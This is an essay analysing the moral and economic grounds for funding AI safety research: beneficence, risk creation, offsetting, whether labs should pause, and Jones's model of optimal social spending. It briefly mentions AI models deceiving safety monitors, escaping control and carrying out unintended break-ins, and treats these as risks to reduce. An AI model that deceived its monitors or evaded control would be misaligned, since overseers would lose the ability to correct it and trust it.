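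Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, tests Murphy's view with a case in which two passers-by, Jane and John, find two children drowning. Each should save one, which would take little sacrifice, but John refuses. Murphy accepts that Jane, having saved one child, has no obligation to save the other, a conclusion that is very hard to believe. Murphy calls the extra demand on Jane unfair only in a loose sense, because the same principle applies to everyone. Horton argues that it is unfair in the ordinary sense, but that how much the unfairness matters depends on how much more Jane would have to sacrifice. Saving the second child would take little sacrifice, so she must do it. If the sacrifice were large enough, she could refuse even though the child would benefit greatly.

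A foundation that can easily afford to give more than its share should probably do so if another donor's failure to give has left important work unfunded and the field can use the money. An employee who has already given away a third of a modest fortune seems to have a much better case for stopping. A lab that creates risk is more like a factory that must filter its own waste even if nine others on the river dump theirs. It has a weaker case for limiting itself to a fair share, because it is addressing a risk it creates rather than contributing to a common pot.

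### Managers and their shareholders

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish, which generally means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. On this view, an executive who spends more on alignment research than is good for profits is giving away the owners' money, which they could have donated themselves.

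This is a serious objection to corporate charity, and therefore to asking a company to pay on grounds of beneficence. It is much weaker against the risk-creation argument. Shareholders have no right to endanger strangers for profit, so they can't authorise a manager to do it for them. Friedman's condition about ethical custom allows this reply. Friedman also recognised that some owners have aims other than profit, such as those who set up a hospital or a school. People who buy shares in a public benefit corporation know that its stated purpose goes beyond making them money.

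Delaware law covers both kinds of company but sets different rules for their directors. Directors of a conventional corporation can consider other groups only so far as this serves the stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). Section 365 of the Delaware Code requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance those interests against the interests of people the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. Greecher, Griffin-Stanco and colleagues report in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (2026) that a Delaware court first ruled on these duties on July 29, 2026. In that case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, the court held that directors selling control of a public benefit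 corporation don't have to seek the best price for stockholders, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Court of Chancery Holds "Revlon Duties" Inapplicable to Directors of PBCs* (2026).

The case concerned the sale of a company, but the same duty to balance interests applies to a safety budget. Anthropic's directors can therefore approve safety work that will never pay for itself, and they cannot use Friedman's objection as a legal excuse for refusing.

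However, the law gives them more freedom than obligation. It sets no minimum for spending on the public benefit. Under the same section of the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to a member of the public just because that person has an interest in the benefit. Companies can also abandon the status more easily now, because Delaware dropped the supermajority vote requirement in 2020, as Cooley notes.

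### Doubts about the danger

Singer could treat the basic facts of famine as beyond dispute, but catastrophe from AI is open to dispute because it has never happened. A sceptic can object that the labs are being asked for billions of dollars based on estimates little better than guesses.

The risk-creation argument doesn't require certainty that harm will occur. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, Barry and Cullity describe someone who recklessly fires a gun in a crowded street. A ballistics expert might have been able to calculate that the bullet would miss everyone, but the shooter didn't know that, so the act was still reckless. They judge the act by the probabilities that fit the evidence the shooter could reasonably be expected to have. By this standard, a company can't escape its duty just by being optimistic, or else the most careless company would owe the least.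 Anthropic has especially weak grounds for citing doubt, because it has told investors that its technology poses existential risks. The break-ins of 2026 show that models sometimes do serious things their developers never intended, though they don't show that extinction is likely.

The lack of any catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety. Hansson points out that even the most sensitive health studies can miss an extra lifetime risk of death of 1 in 100. People commonly propose ignoring only much smaller risks, usually below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. A sceptic who thinks AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone therefore believes it exposes each person to at least ten times the risk these limits would allow. The limits come from ordinary hazards, and any such figure for AI is a guess. But a sceptic who doubts that catastrophe is likely still hasn't shown that the chance is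 small enough to ignore.

Doubt weakens the argument from beneficence more than the argument from promises. A donor who has looked into the matter and thinks the risk is tiny or the research is useless should give the money to something else. OpenAI's promise about compute didn't depend on anyone proving that the danger was real, so scepticism wouldn't release the company from it.

### Should a lab stop instead?

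Suppose a driver knows that his brakes fail one time in ten. He donates generously to brake research but keeps driving past a school every morning. People would tell him to stop driving rather than to donate more.

Critics who want frontier labs to stop think the labs are in much the same position. They argue that if a lab believes it is running a serious risk of killing people who never agreed to that risk, it should stop. Debating whether safety deserves 6 or 30 percent of compute assumes that the lab may carry on, which is what it needs to justify. Stopping is also in the lab's power, so Singer's strong principle requires it unless the lab would lose something of comparable importance, and market share wouldn't qualify.

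Engineering practice supports the critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk explains that engineers would rather replace a flammable material than install fire extinguishers, because unforeseen events can ignite the material as long as it is there. Extra safeguards also help less if one event can defeat them all, as when three safety valves burn in the same factory fire. A lab that trains a dangerous model and relies on monitors is like a factory that keeps the flammable material and installs extinguishers. A model that learns to deceive one monitor may also be able to deceive similar ones.

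Labs could reply that if advanced AI would speed up medicine, stopping could lead to deaths too, and that this loss might be comparably important. They would need evidence of how long the delay would be and how many people would die because of it, and Hansson's rule would still require that the people at risk get a fair share of the gain. Labs could also point out that stopping doesn't remove every danger, because released models stay in use and, as Gan assumes, keep adding some danger each month. That is a reason to keep a safety team after stopping, but it doesn't justify training something more dangerous.

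Stopping can also be temporary or partial. A lab can hold back one model until it has better evidence of safety, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026. A lab that wrongly refuses to stop still has to pay for safety, just as the driver who insists on driving should at least go slowly, but paying doesn't make it right to continue.

### Can safety spending make the risk permissible?

A lab might claim that its safety work cancels out the danger it creates. Climate ethicists have debated a similar claim at length. *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (Barry and Cullity 2022) concludes that pairing a risky action with one that reduces risk sometimes, but not always, makes the risky action permissible. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* describes their main cases, which all involve boats on a river.

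A boat trip releases 100 units of a toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death downstream. If the boater also runs a machine that removes 100 units, people downstream are no worse off than if he had stayed at home, and Barry and Cullity judge the trip permissible. But if the people downstream had already paid him to remove those 100 units, he owed them that work anyway, so it can't also excuse his trip. If he instead removes no toxin and pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a trip that would have released the same amount, Barry and Cullity judge that this doesn't excuse his trip either, because he has replaced Ned's dangerous trip with his own.

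The second case implies that a lab can't count safety work it already owed. OpenAI promised safety work in 2023, so it can't also use that work to excuse the risks of a new model. The third case is a problem for labs that publish their safety methods. Publication may make rivals' models safer, which is valuable, but like paying Ned to stay at home, it reduces a danger that somebody else would have created and doesn't reduce the lab's own contribution.

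Alignment research has no close equivalent to the machine that removes toxin. Training a lab's own model to be safer is more like fitting the boat with a cleaner engine, which makes the trip acceptable only if what still comes out is harmless enough. No one knows how to measure how much research would cancel a given chance of disaster, so a lab can't look up a price for it as it could for carbon offsets. *Carbon Offsetting* (Baras, 2024) argues that avoiding emissions is morally better than offsetting them, and describes the view it rejects as implying that an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without guilt by paying $210 for offsets.

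Timing is another difference. Barry and Cullity start from an estimate that a lifetime of emissions costs other people about six months of life in total. They calculate that if offsets take effect a year late on average, the remaining harm is about four hours of life, because the gases would otherwise have stayed in the air for more than 1,000 years. With AI, a year's delay could be disastrous, because research that arrives after a model has caused a catastrophe can't prevent it.

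Who benefits also matters. Barry and Cullity describe Greg, who pollutes one river and cleans up another, and they doubt that helping people on the second river justifies endangering people on the first. They also deny that someone may skip a precaution and spend the money on doing more good elsewhere. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) likewise argues that duties to the particular people one puts at risk can take priority over more effective charity. A founder who gives billions to global health may do enormous good without reducing what the lab owes to the people it endangers. Safety research mostly avoids this problem if the harm is extinction, because it protects the same people the lab puts at risk. The problem remains for smaller harms, such as a break-in at a company that gets nothing from the lab's research.

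Labs often defend themselves by saying that if they stopped, less careful rivals would build the same models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a careful lab, rivals' models would create a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The lab's research cuts that to 5 percent, but its own models add 3 points, for a total of 8 percent. Although the lab has lowered the overall risk, Barry and Cullity's test would still count those 3 points against it, because it gets no credit for preventing wrongs that others would have committed.

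Berkey thinks the test is too strict. In one of his cases, the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater has $100 to spend on making up for his trip. If he spends it all on removing the 100 units his trip added and Ned goes boating, the river ends up with 1,100. If he spends $50 on stopping Ned and $50 on removing 50 units, it ends up with 1,050. The people downstream would prefer the second plan, and Berkey finds it implausible to allow the first and forbid the second. His rule requires the boater to spend at least what it would cost to remove all his pollution, and to use the money in the way that leaves people safest.

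But if no machine can remove the toxin, Berkey forbids the trip too, even if the boater pays Ned to stay at home. Frontier labs are close to that situation, because nobody knows how to remove the risk from a very capable model at any price. If a lab really lowers the total danger, I think the people exposed would have good reason to want it to continue, and a strict rule against it would be hard to defend to them. But every lab can claim to be more careful than its rivals, and they can't all be right. A lab that uses this defence should have to prove to outsiders who don't profit from the answer that it lowers the total danger.

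Safety spending can make a risk permissible mainly by reducing it to a level the lab can justify to the people exposed. A lab that gets there with 5 percent of its compute has spent enough. If the risk is still too high after the lab spends 50 percent, it should hold the model back unless it can show that going ahead makes those people safer overall.

| Ground | Payer | What would discharge the duty |
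|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Anyone with money to spare, including donors with no tie to AI | Giving to the most effective causes until more would cost something comparably important (strong form) or morally significant (moderate form) |
| Risk creation | Labs and the people who direct them | Reducing the danger from their own models to a justifiable level, or holding the models back |
| Benefit | Shareholders, staff with stock and others who profit | Giving up a fair part of the gain in a way that helps the people at risk |
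| Commitment | Whoever made the promise | Doing what they promised |

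## Which other uses of the money are comparably significant?

Under Singer's strong principle, labs and donors may decline to fund alignment research only if funding it would mean giving up something of comparable significance. The money or chips could instead help train a better model, answer a patient's questions, reward a shareholder or buy malaria nets. Four questions help to decide whether such a use matters enough to justify not spending more on alignment.

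- What would the next dollar achieve there? A programme can be very valuable as a whole and still have little use for more money.
- Would someone else pay for it? If so, a payer who leaves it to them gives up very little.
- Who has a claim on the money? People whom a lab has endangered can demand things that strangers can only hope for.
- Does it reduce the risk of catastrophe? If it does, it may be another way to meet the same obligation.

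For a donor with no tie to AI, the first two questions matter most, because the donor aims to do as much good as possible. For a lab, the claims of the people it endangers matter more.

A use also has to compete with alignment for the same money. For example, a lab with $10 billion to spend might owe $1 billion to alignment research and $1 billion to job applicants harmed by its hiring software, and plan to spend the other $8 billion on a new model. The lab couldn't say that compensating the applicants left it too little money for alignment research, because it could take the money from the new model's budget.

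### Staying at the frontier

Capability research does badly on all four questions. The next dollar brings a more capable model slightly sooner, and investors are eager to provide that dollar. Nobody outside the lab has a right to the new model by a particular date, and the model adds to the danger. To defend this spending, a lab therefore has to show that the money does more than produce a better model.

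Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) offers such a defence, arguing that useful safety research needs frontier models. The company gives four main reasons. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, work only on large models. Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow. And if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to prove it. Anthropic adds that renting access to another company's model isn't enough, because researchers who want to study a model's internal workings or retrain it need to develop it themselves. *The Checklist*, a plan by an Anthropic researcher, likewise warns that the company's safety work would suffer if it botched a major training run or missed a big change in methods.

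The other part of the defence is that Anthropic pushes rivals to copy its responsible practices, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people tell them this. He thinks the effect is stronger when Anthropic leads the industry, but he acknowledges that leading also speeds everyone up.

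OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says the strongest case for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them as a defence against other AI (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness.

Critics reply that the defence serves the interests of the companies making it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the commercial race Amodei warns about, and he doesn't think the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to build more powerful AI encourages others to race too, whatever else it encourages them to do. He also notes that a lab can set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes that this works to some extent, though less powerfully.

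I think the critics are right about the margin. Anthropic's four reasons explain why a safety-minded lab might want a frontier model, but not why it would need the best one or need it three months sooner. In 2022 the company acted consistently with its defence when it trained the first version of Claude and prioritised using it for safety research over releasing it. By 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve AI, and the company claimed it would lose to rivals if it didn't manage this. If the main reason to build these models is to study them, 6 percent of research compute also seems a low share for safety, even though many safety experiments need little compute.

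The defence also depends on how hard alignment turns out to be. In the 2023 essay, Anthropic describes a pessimistic scenario in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. It says its job would then be to prove the danger and raise the alarm, and that developers must not build such systems. It also says it should always act as though this scenario might be true unless it has enough evidence to the contrary. A lab that takes this seriously can't treat its place at the frontier as a permanent justification.

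Evidence could settle some of the disagreement. Researchers could list the alignment findings that labs rely on most and check how capable a model each one required. If most of them came from models a year behind the best, a lab could do the work without leading. Researchers could also compare how readily rivals copied Anthropic's practices when it was behind and when it was ahead, and check whether rivals trained new models faster after its major releases. Much of the current evidence for Anthropic's influence comes from Amodei's account of his own recruits, which is hard to verify because, as Mowshowitz points out, a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to praise its safety practices.

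### The cost of delay

A lab can also defend capability research by arguing that if advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it to pay for more safety work could lead to more deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, develops this argument in most detail. He is a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he supposes that superintelligence could restore the old and sick to the health of 20-year-olds. If people then kept a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying each year, they would live about another 1,400 years on average,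 compared with about 40 now. So launching superintelligence immediately, rather than never, increases average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone at once. The inequality holds for any x below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence only raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the limit would be 33 percent.

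Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time, since the choice between now and never isn't very realistic. In his model, it is usually best to launch at once when the initial risk is low, and typically best to wait a few years when it is higher. The best delay is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes the launch safe enough and very slow progress makes waiting pointless. In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study. In many cases Bostrom then recommends developing the system quickly and pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

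His figures also give a simple way to weigh a delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, or 0.8 percent of eight billion. Even if superintelligence would end all those deaths on the day it arrived, a year's delay would save as many lives as it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of universal death by 0.8 percentage points. The AI Futures Project's estimates, as Gan uses them, imply that a 12-month pause would lower the chance of losing control by 35 points. Amodei gives no number, but he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. On either view, a year's delay is easily justified. But for someone who puts the initial risk at 1 percent, the delay would have to remove most of that risk, so the lives lost by waiting are a serious objection.

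Bostrom's model makes short delays look worse than this because it assumes that everyone has the same constant chance of dying each year. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, that assumption implies that one person in 40 dies each year, or 200 million people. The actual number is about a third of that because so many people are young.

Moving some compute to safety would also delay AI progress by much less than a year. Suppose every lab moved a tenth of its capability research compute to safety, and this slowed progress by a tenth. A system due in 12 months would arrive about 40 days late. On the same assumptions, the move would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that everyone dies by about 0.09 percentage points. Economic growth would also arrive later, which could cost a lot of money, but people could still enjoy the growth once it came.

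In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this, and in a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he warns that a full answer would have to consider other important factors. Häggström still holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this part first, because policymakers might follow it. He also objects that Bostrom's calculation mostly ignores what people want. He thinks most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but he doesn't insist on unanimity because that would amount to a ban.

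The objection about consent seems to me the most damaging, because it undermines the comparison with surgery. A heart patient accepts a risk to his own life, whereas a lab that launches superintelligence imposes the risk on everyone, including healthy people who would rather wait. Bostrom himself notes that the old and the sick have reason to want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable do. A lab has no special authority to settle this conflict between groups.

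Labs also tend to use this argument alongside another that conflicts with it. A lab may say that if it slowed down, rivals would build the same systems anyway, but in that case its slowdown would hardly delay the cures. If its slowdown did delay them a lot, it would also delay the danger a lot. The full harm from delay occurs only if the leading labs slow down together. Bostrom lists ways a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by moving development into secret military programmes. These are good reasons to be careful about a pause, but most don't apply to a lab that keeps working and gives more of its compute to safety.

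### Customers and investors

Customers have a better claim than a future model does, because they have paid for a service. But for many of them, another hour of compute provides only a modest benefit, such as a faster answer or another draft of some code, and a rival could often supply it. A hospital that relies on a model has a stronger claim, but a lab that needs chips for safety research can ask other customers to wait first. Medical research deserves priority too, although a discovery made today may take years to save many lives. Bostrom points out that new treatments must pass clinical trials and then take more time to reach large numbers of patients. So medical uses can excuse a lab from cutting those services, but not from cutting the rest.

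Customers' payments also fund the lab, including its safety work, which would be a strong reason to protect services if the lab were short of cash. For now, Anthropic has ample cash, with about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Doubling its safety compute for half a year would take less than 0.3 percent of that, on the earlier rough estimate of $356 million. Anthropic still needs revenue because it has around $450 billion of cloud computing agreements over the next seven to ten years, but its immediate shortage is of chips and skilled people.

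Investors provided much of that cash, and a company that took it owes them honest management, but not the highest possible return if it told them not to expect one. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). It also says it can't promise to achieve its stated purpose of benefiting humanity (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). Anyone who bought shares after those warnings has a weak complaint if safety work lowers profits.

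OpenAI's investors have an even weaker claim. When OpenAI's board decides safety and security questions, the company's certificate of incorporation requires it to consider only the mission, not shareholders' interests, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*. The directors would therefore break the company's own rule if they used investor returns to justify a small safety budget. Profit still matters indirectly at both companies, because a lab that can't raise money may have to stop all its work, including its safety work. That could excuse a struggling lab from spending heavily on safety while it continues to serve customers with its existing models, but not from making its next model safe.

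### Security, misuse and harms people already suffer

Security and protection against misuse have the strongest case of any competing use of money inside a lab, because they reduce the same danger as alignment research. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists them beside alignment among the areas where the company says it must quickly become much better prepared. Alignment can't replace them. A thief who steals a well-aligned model can retrain it to be dangerous, and a model that reliably does what its user intends would also help a user who intends to spread a disease. Nobody outside a lab can secure its systems, so the work won't happen unless the lab pays for it.

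A lab that spends an extra $100 million on security instead of alignment may have made a good choice. It should keep favoring security until another dollar would reduce total risk equally in either area, though no one can yet calculate where that point is. The choice is harder to justify when the spending mostly protects the lab's trade secrets, because the lab would have bought that protection anyway.

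Reducing bias and job loss does little to prevent a catastrophe, but both problems still matter. Someone whom a biased model wrongly rejects for a job has actually been harmed, and the lab responsible owes that person a remedy. Compensating the applicant doesn't entitle the lab to risk a disaster that would hurt the applicant and everyone else, even if the future victims of a disaster that may never happen can seem to have a weaker claim. As in the example of the lab with $10 billion, it can take the money for both the remedy and preventing a disaster from capability research.

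The lab also has more control over some harms than others. It can test a model for bias before selling it, and the tests are cheap compared with training. Job loss depends on thousands of employers, and governments can respond to it with taxes and unemployment insurance. A lab's next dollar would probably do much less about job loss than about bias, unless it paid for something only the lab can provide, such as data on which tasks its models are taking over.

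### Global health and pandemics

Donors have other uses for their money that are much harder to dismiss. GiveWell, which researches charities and directs money to the most cost-effective ones, publishes estimates of what it costs to save a life. The table uses GiveWell's estimates for grants made from 2022 to 2024, listed in *Our Top Charities* (2025), to show how much alignment research would have to achieve to be as cost-effective. It assumes that an AI catastrophe would kill all eight billion people.

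| Programme | Cost per life saved | Lives saved by $1 billion | Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 | 286,000 | 0.0036 percentage points |
| Malaria medicine | $4,000 | 250,000 | 0.0031 percentage points |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $4,500 | 222,000 | 0.0028 percentage points |
| Malaria nets | $5,500 | 182,000 | 0.0023 percentage points |

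At about $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Alignment research matches that if the same sum lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. This looks like a very easy threshold to meet, and many people who worry about AI conclude that alignment research must meet it.

But nobody has measured how much risk a dollar of alignment research removes. Researchers can measure the effect of bed nets by giving them to some villages before others and comparing the deaths. If $1 billion of alignment research lowered the risk by only one in a million, as in the earlier invented example, it would do a twenty-fifth as much good as the same sum spent on global health. Some spending could even increase the danger by helping to make AI more capable.

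The bar also looks higher to people who think catastrophe is unlikely. If the chance is 10 percent, $1 billion has to remove one part in 4,000 of the danger, which sounds achievable. If it is 1 in 10,000, the same money has to remove a quarter of the danger. A donor can therefore accept all of GiveWell's figures and still reasonably choose either cause. (Counting future generations would favour alignment further.)

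The table uses average costs, which makes global health look somewhat better than it would for a new donor. In 2025, GiveWell generally considered funding programmes that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while its spending averaged about 16 times the benchmark. If extra money went to programmes near the minimum, each dollar would do about half as much good as the average. At $10,000 per life, alignment research would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only 0.00125 percentage points to match global health.

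Another $1 billion would also be a lot for GiveWell to absorb in one year. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, $303 million was 71 percent of the money it directed that year, which implies a total of about $427 million. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of both global health and AI safety, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, according to an Associated Press story published by KSL. Anthropic's founders have also said they will give away shares worth $112 billion at the flotation price. If much of that goes to global health, the cheapest ways to save lives may have little left to fund, and the next donor will have to pay more per life saved. Extra money could also achieve less per dollar in alignment research, where good researchers are scarce.

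For a donor with no tie to AI, global health is clearly of comparable significance. People are dying now of diseases that cost little to prevent, and the evidence that donations help them is far better than any evidence for alignment research. Global health is not a comparable use of a lab's money, because good done elsewhere doesn't reduce what the lab owes to the people it endangers. A founder is both a donor and responsible for a lab, but he can still fairly give his own fortune to malaria nets if he thinks they do the most good.

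Pandemic prevention falls between the two causes. Governments have strong reasons to fund it, but it also protects people if someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, which is one of the dangers Amodei lists. Better disease surveillance, for example, would help whether an outbreak was natural or caused by such a weapon. A donor can therefore treat money spent on pandemic prevention as a partial substitute for AI safety funding. A lab could make the same argument for work on preventing misuse of its own models, but that work wouldn't help if a model itself escaped control.

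### Spending on oneself

Personal consumption is the weakest excuse very rich people have for not funding alignment research. Another $1 million would barely change the life of a founder who keeps $50 million, but by GiveWell's estimates it would save roughly 200 lives. Spending it on a second yacht would fulfill no obligation to anyone else and wouldn't make AI safer.

A junior employee can have a much better reason to keep money, such as a sick parent, a first home or the wish to be able to resign if the company behaves badly. Keeping money for that last reason may even reduce the risk a little, because people who can afford to leave find it easier to object. According to KSL, many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. When they can, the company will match their gifts of stock with more shares. An employee who sells stock to buy a luxury therefore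 deprives a charity of more than the luxury costs, so the luxury has to matter correspondingly more to justify not donating.

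## How much should society spend to reduce catastrophic AI risk?

A society deciding how much of its income to spend on AI safety has to weigh safety against everything else people would buy with the money, whereas a donor choosing between alignment research and malaria nets wants to know which saves more lives per dollar. Economists have a standard method for weighing safety against consumption, and several have recently applied it to AI. Their estimates of how much society should spend range from nothing to almost everything people consume.

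### The price of a small risk

The value of a statistical life is the money people give up for small cuts in their risk of death, divided by the expected number of deaths avoided. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to avoid one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million, though none of them has put a price on certain death. US government agencies use about that figure, or a little more, to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

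The most that typical Americans would pay for safety is $10 million per life saved, about 2,000 times what it costs GiveWell's recommended programmes to save a life in a poor country (roughly $5,000). A donor looks for the least expensive way to save a life, whereas a government doing cost-benefit analysis approves any measure that costs less than $10 million per life. The government can therefore have good reason to fund AI safety work that a donor should pass over.

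*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies the $10 million figure to AI. If AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, an average American should be willing to pay 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000, to remove that chance. This is more than annual gross domestic product (GDP) per person, about $86,000. Spread over 20 years, the payment would be roughly 5 percent of GDP a year.

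Jones uses Covid-19 to show that such sums aren't absurd. The disease had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent, and the United States effectively gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response, mostly because people stayed at home and produced less. An earlier paper he wrote with two colleagues estimated that Americans would be willing to pay far more, 28 percent of GDP, to avoid the pandemic, based on an early mortality estimate of 0.44 percent. Jones doesn't claim that 4 percent was the right amount, and he prefers not to rely on the analogy. Covid was already killing people, and those who stayed at home mainly protected themselves. Still, the response shows that a rich country will give up a noticeable part of its income when the danger seems real.

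### Jones's model, step by step

The right amount to spend depends on how much the spending lowers the risk, as well as on people's willingness to pay. People shouldn't pay $100,000 for something that barely lowers the risk, so Jones models the risk as depending on how much people spend.

The model uses one typical person to represent everyone. This person spends part of their income on reducing AI risk and consumes the rest. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and survivors enjoy the rest of their lives. The person is selfish and puts no value on future generations, but the model assumes that everyone spends the same amount at the same time. A selfish person choosing alone would let the other 340 million Americans pay, since one person's payment hardly changes the risk.

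They should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of safety. At that point

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

where s is the share of income that goes to safety. The symbol η stands for the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 percent. The remaining risk is δ, and v is the value of the rest of a person's life, counted in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 a year each, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption.

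For a rough lower bound, Jones assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that spending 1 percent more cuts it by 0.01 percent of its current level. Multiplying the ratio of those two changes, 0.01, by the 1 percent risk and by 180 gives 1.8 percent of GDP.

The full version needs a rule for how the risk falls as spending rises. He uses

δ(x) = δ₀(1 − φ) + δ₀φe^(−kx)

where x is spending, δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the fraction of the risk that money can remove. The rest stays however much people spend. The constant k determines how quickly the removable part shrinks. Jones sets it by asking what fraction of the removable risk would disappear if society devoted an entire year's GDP to the problem.

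In the baseline case, the starting risk of extinction is 1 percent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75 percent. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. The table gives the published results when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending (percent of GDP a year) | Risk that remains (percent) |
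|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Starting risk of 0.5 percent | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Starting risk of 2 percent | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |

Adding one future generation the size of the present population would nearly double the baseline, to 29.5 percent.

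As spending becomes more effective at reducing risk, the optimal amount first rises and then falls. If spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the removable risk instead of half, the equation gives about 11 percent of GDP. Halving the effectiveness again reduces the answer to zero. Spending is worthwhile only if a year's GDP would remove more than about 15 percent of the removable risk, because below that level even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. When spending is very effective, the optimal amount falls because society can get most of the available safety for less money.

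### Ten million guesses

Nobody knows the right values for these assumptions, so Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable fraction ranged from none to all, and spending a year's GDP eliminated between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk. The value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million, and the period before the danger arrives ranged from 5 to 20 years.

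Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent. When Jones let the starting risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of runs in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 13 percent.

The zeros come from runs in which the risk is tiny, or money does little to reduce it, or both. As an approximation, the model recommends spending nothing when

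effectiveness × years × willingness to pay < 1

where willingness to pay is what removing the whole removable risk would be worth, in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, which is 3, so spending is worthwhile. With spending a fifth as effective, the product is 0.6 and the best amount is zero. The same happens if the starting risk is 0.1 percent.

Some of the results of zero optimal spending also depend on the assumed curve relating spending to risk reduction. Jones's formula gives the first dollar only a modest return. With a square-root curve, like the one Gan uses for safety learning, the first dollars achieve so much that some spending is always worthwhile. Someone who thinks cheap, useful safety work is still unfunded should therefore not treat the third of runs with zero optimal spending as evidence that society might be right to spend nothing.

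### A bill for one year or for ten?

A more serious problem with the published percentages is that the spending would cost a selfish person more than the reduction in risk is worth to them. At the $56,000 annual income that Jones uses, spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs each person about $88,000. That spending lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life.

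The mismatch seems to arise because the equation counts the effect of ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. Counting the cost for all ten years changes the answer in the same way as dividing the starting risk by ten. At the baseline starting risk of 1 percent, the first dollar then buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the best amount to spend is zero. It stays at zero until the starting risk exceeds about 2.4 percent.

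Counting the costs over the full decade makes the case for large spending depend much more on how big the danger is, but doesn't refute it. The 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones published for a risk of 0.5 percent is the corrected answer for a risk of 5 percent, and his 15.8 percent is the corrected answer for a risk of 10 percent. Risks of 5 and 10 percent are also the median estimates, depending on how the question was worded, in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Jones's conclusion therefore still holds at the researchers' estimates, but at a risk of 1 percent it holds only if spending is much more effective than his baseline assumes. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, where he teaches, Jones said that even a 1 percent probability justifies economically large action, but his corrected baseline doesn't support that.

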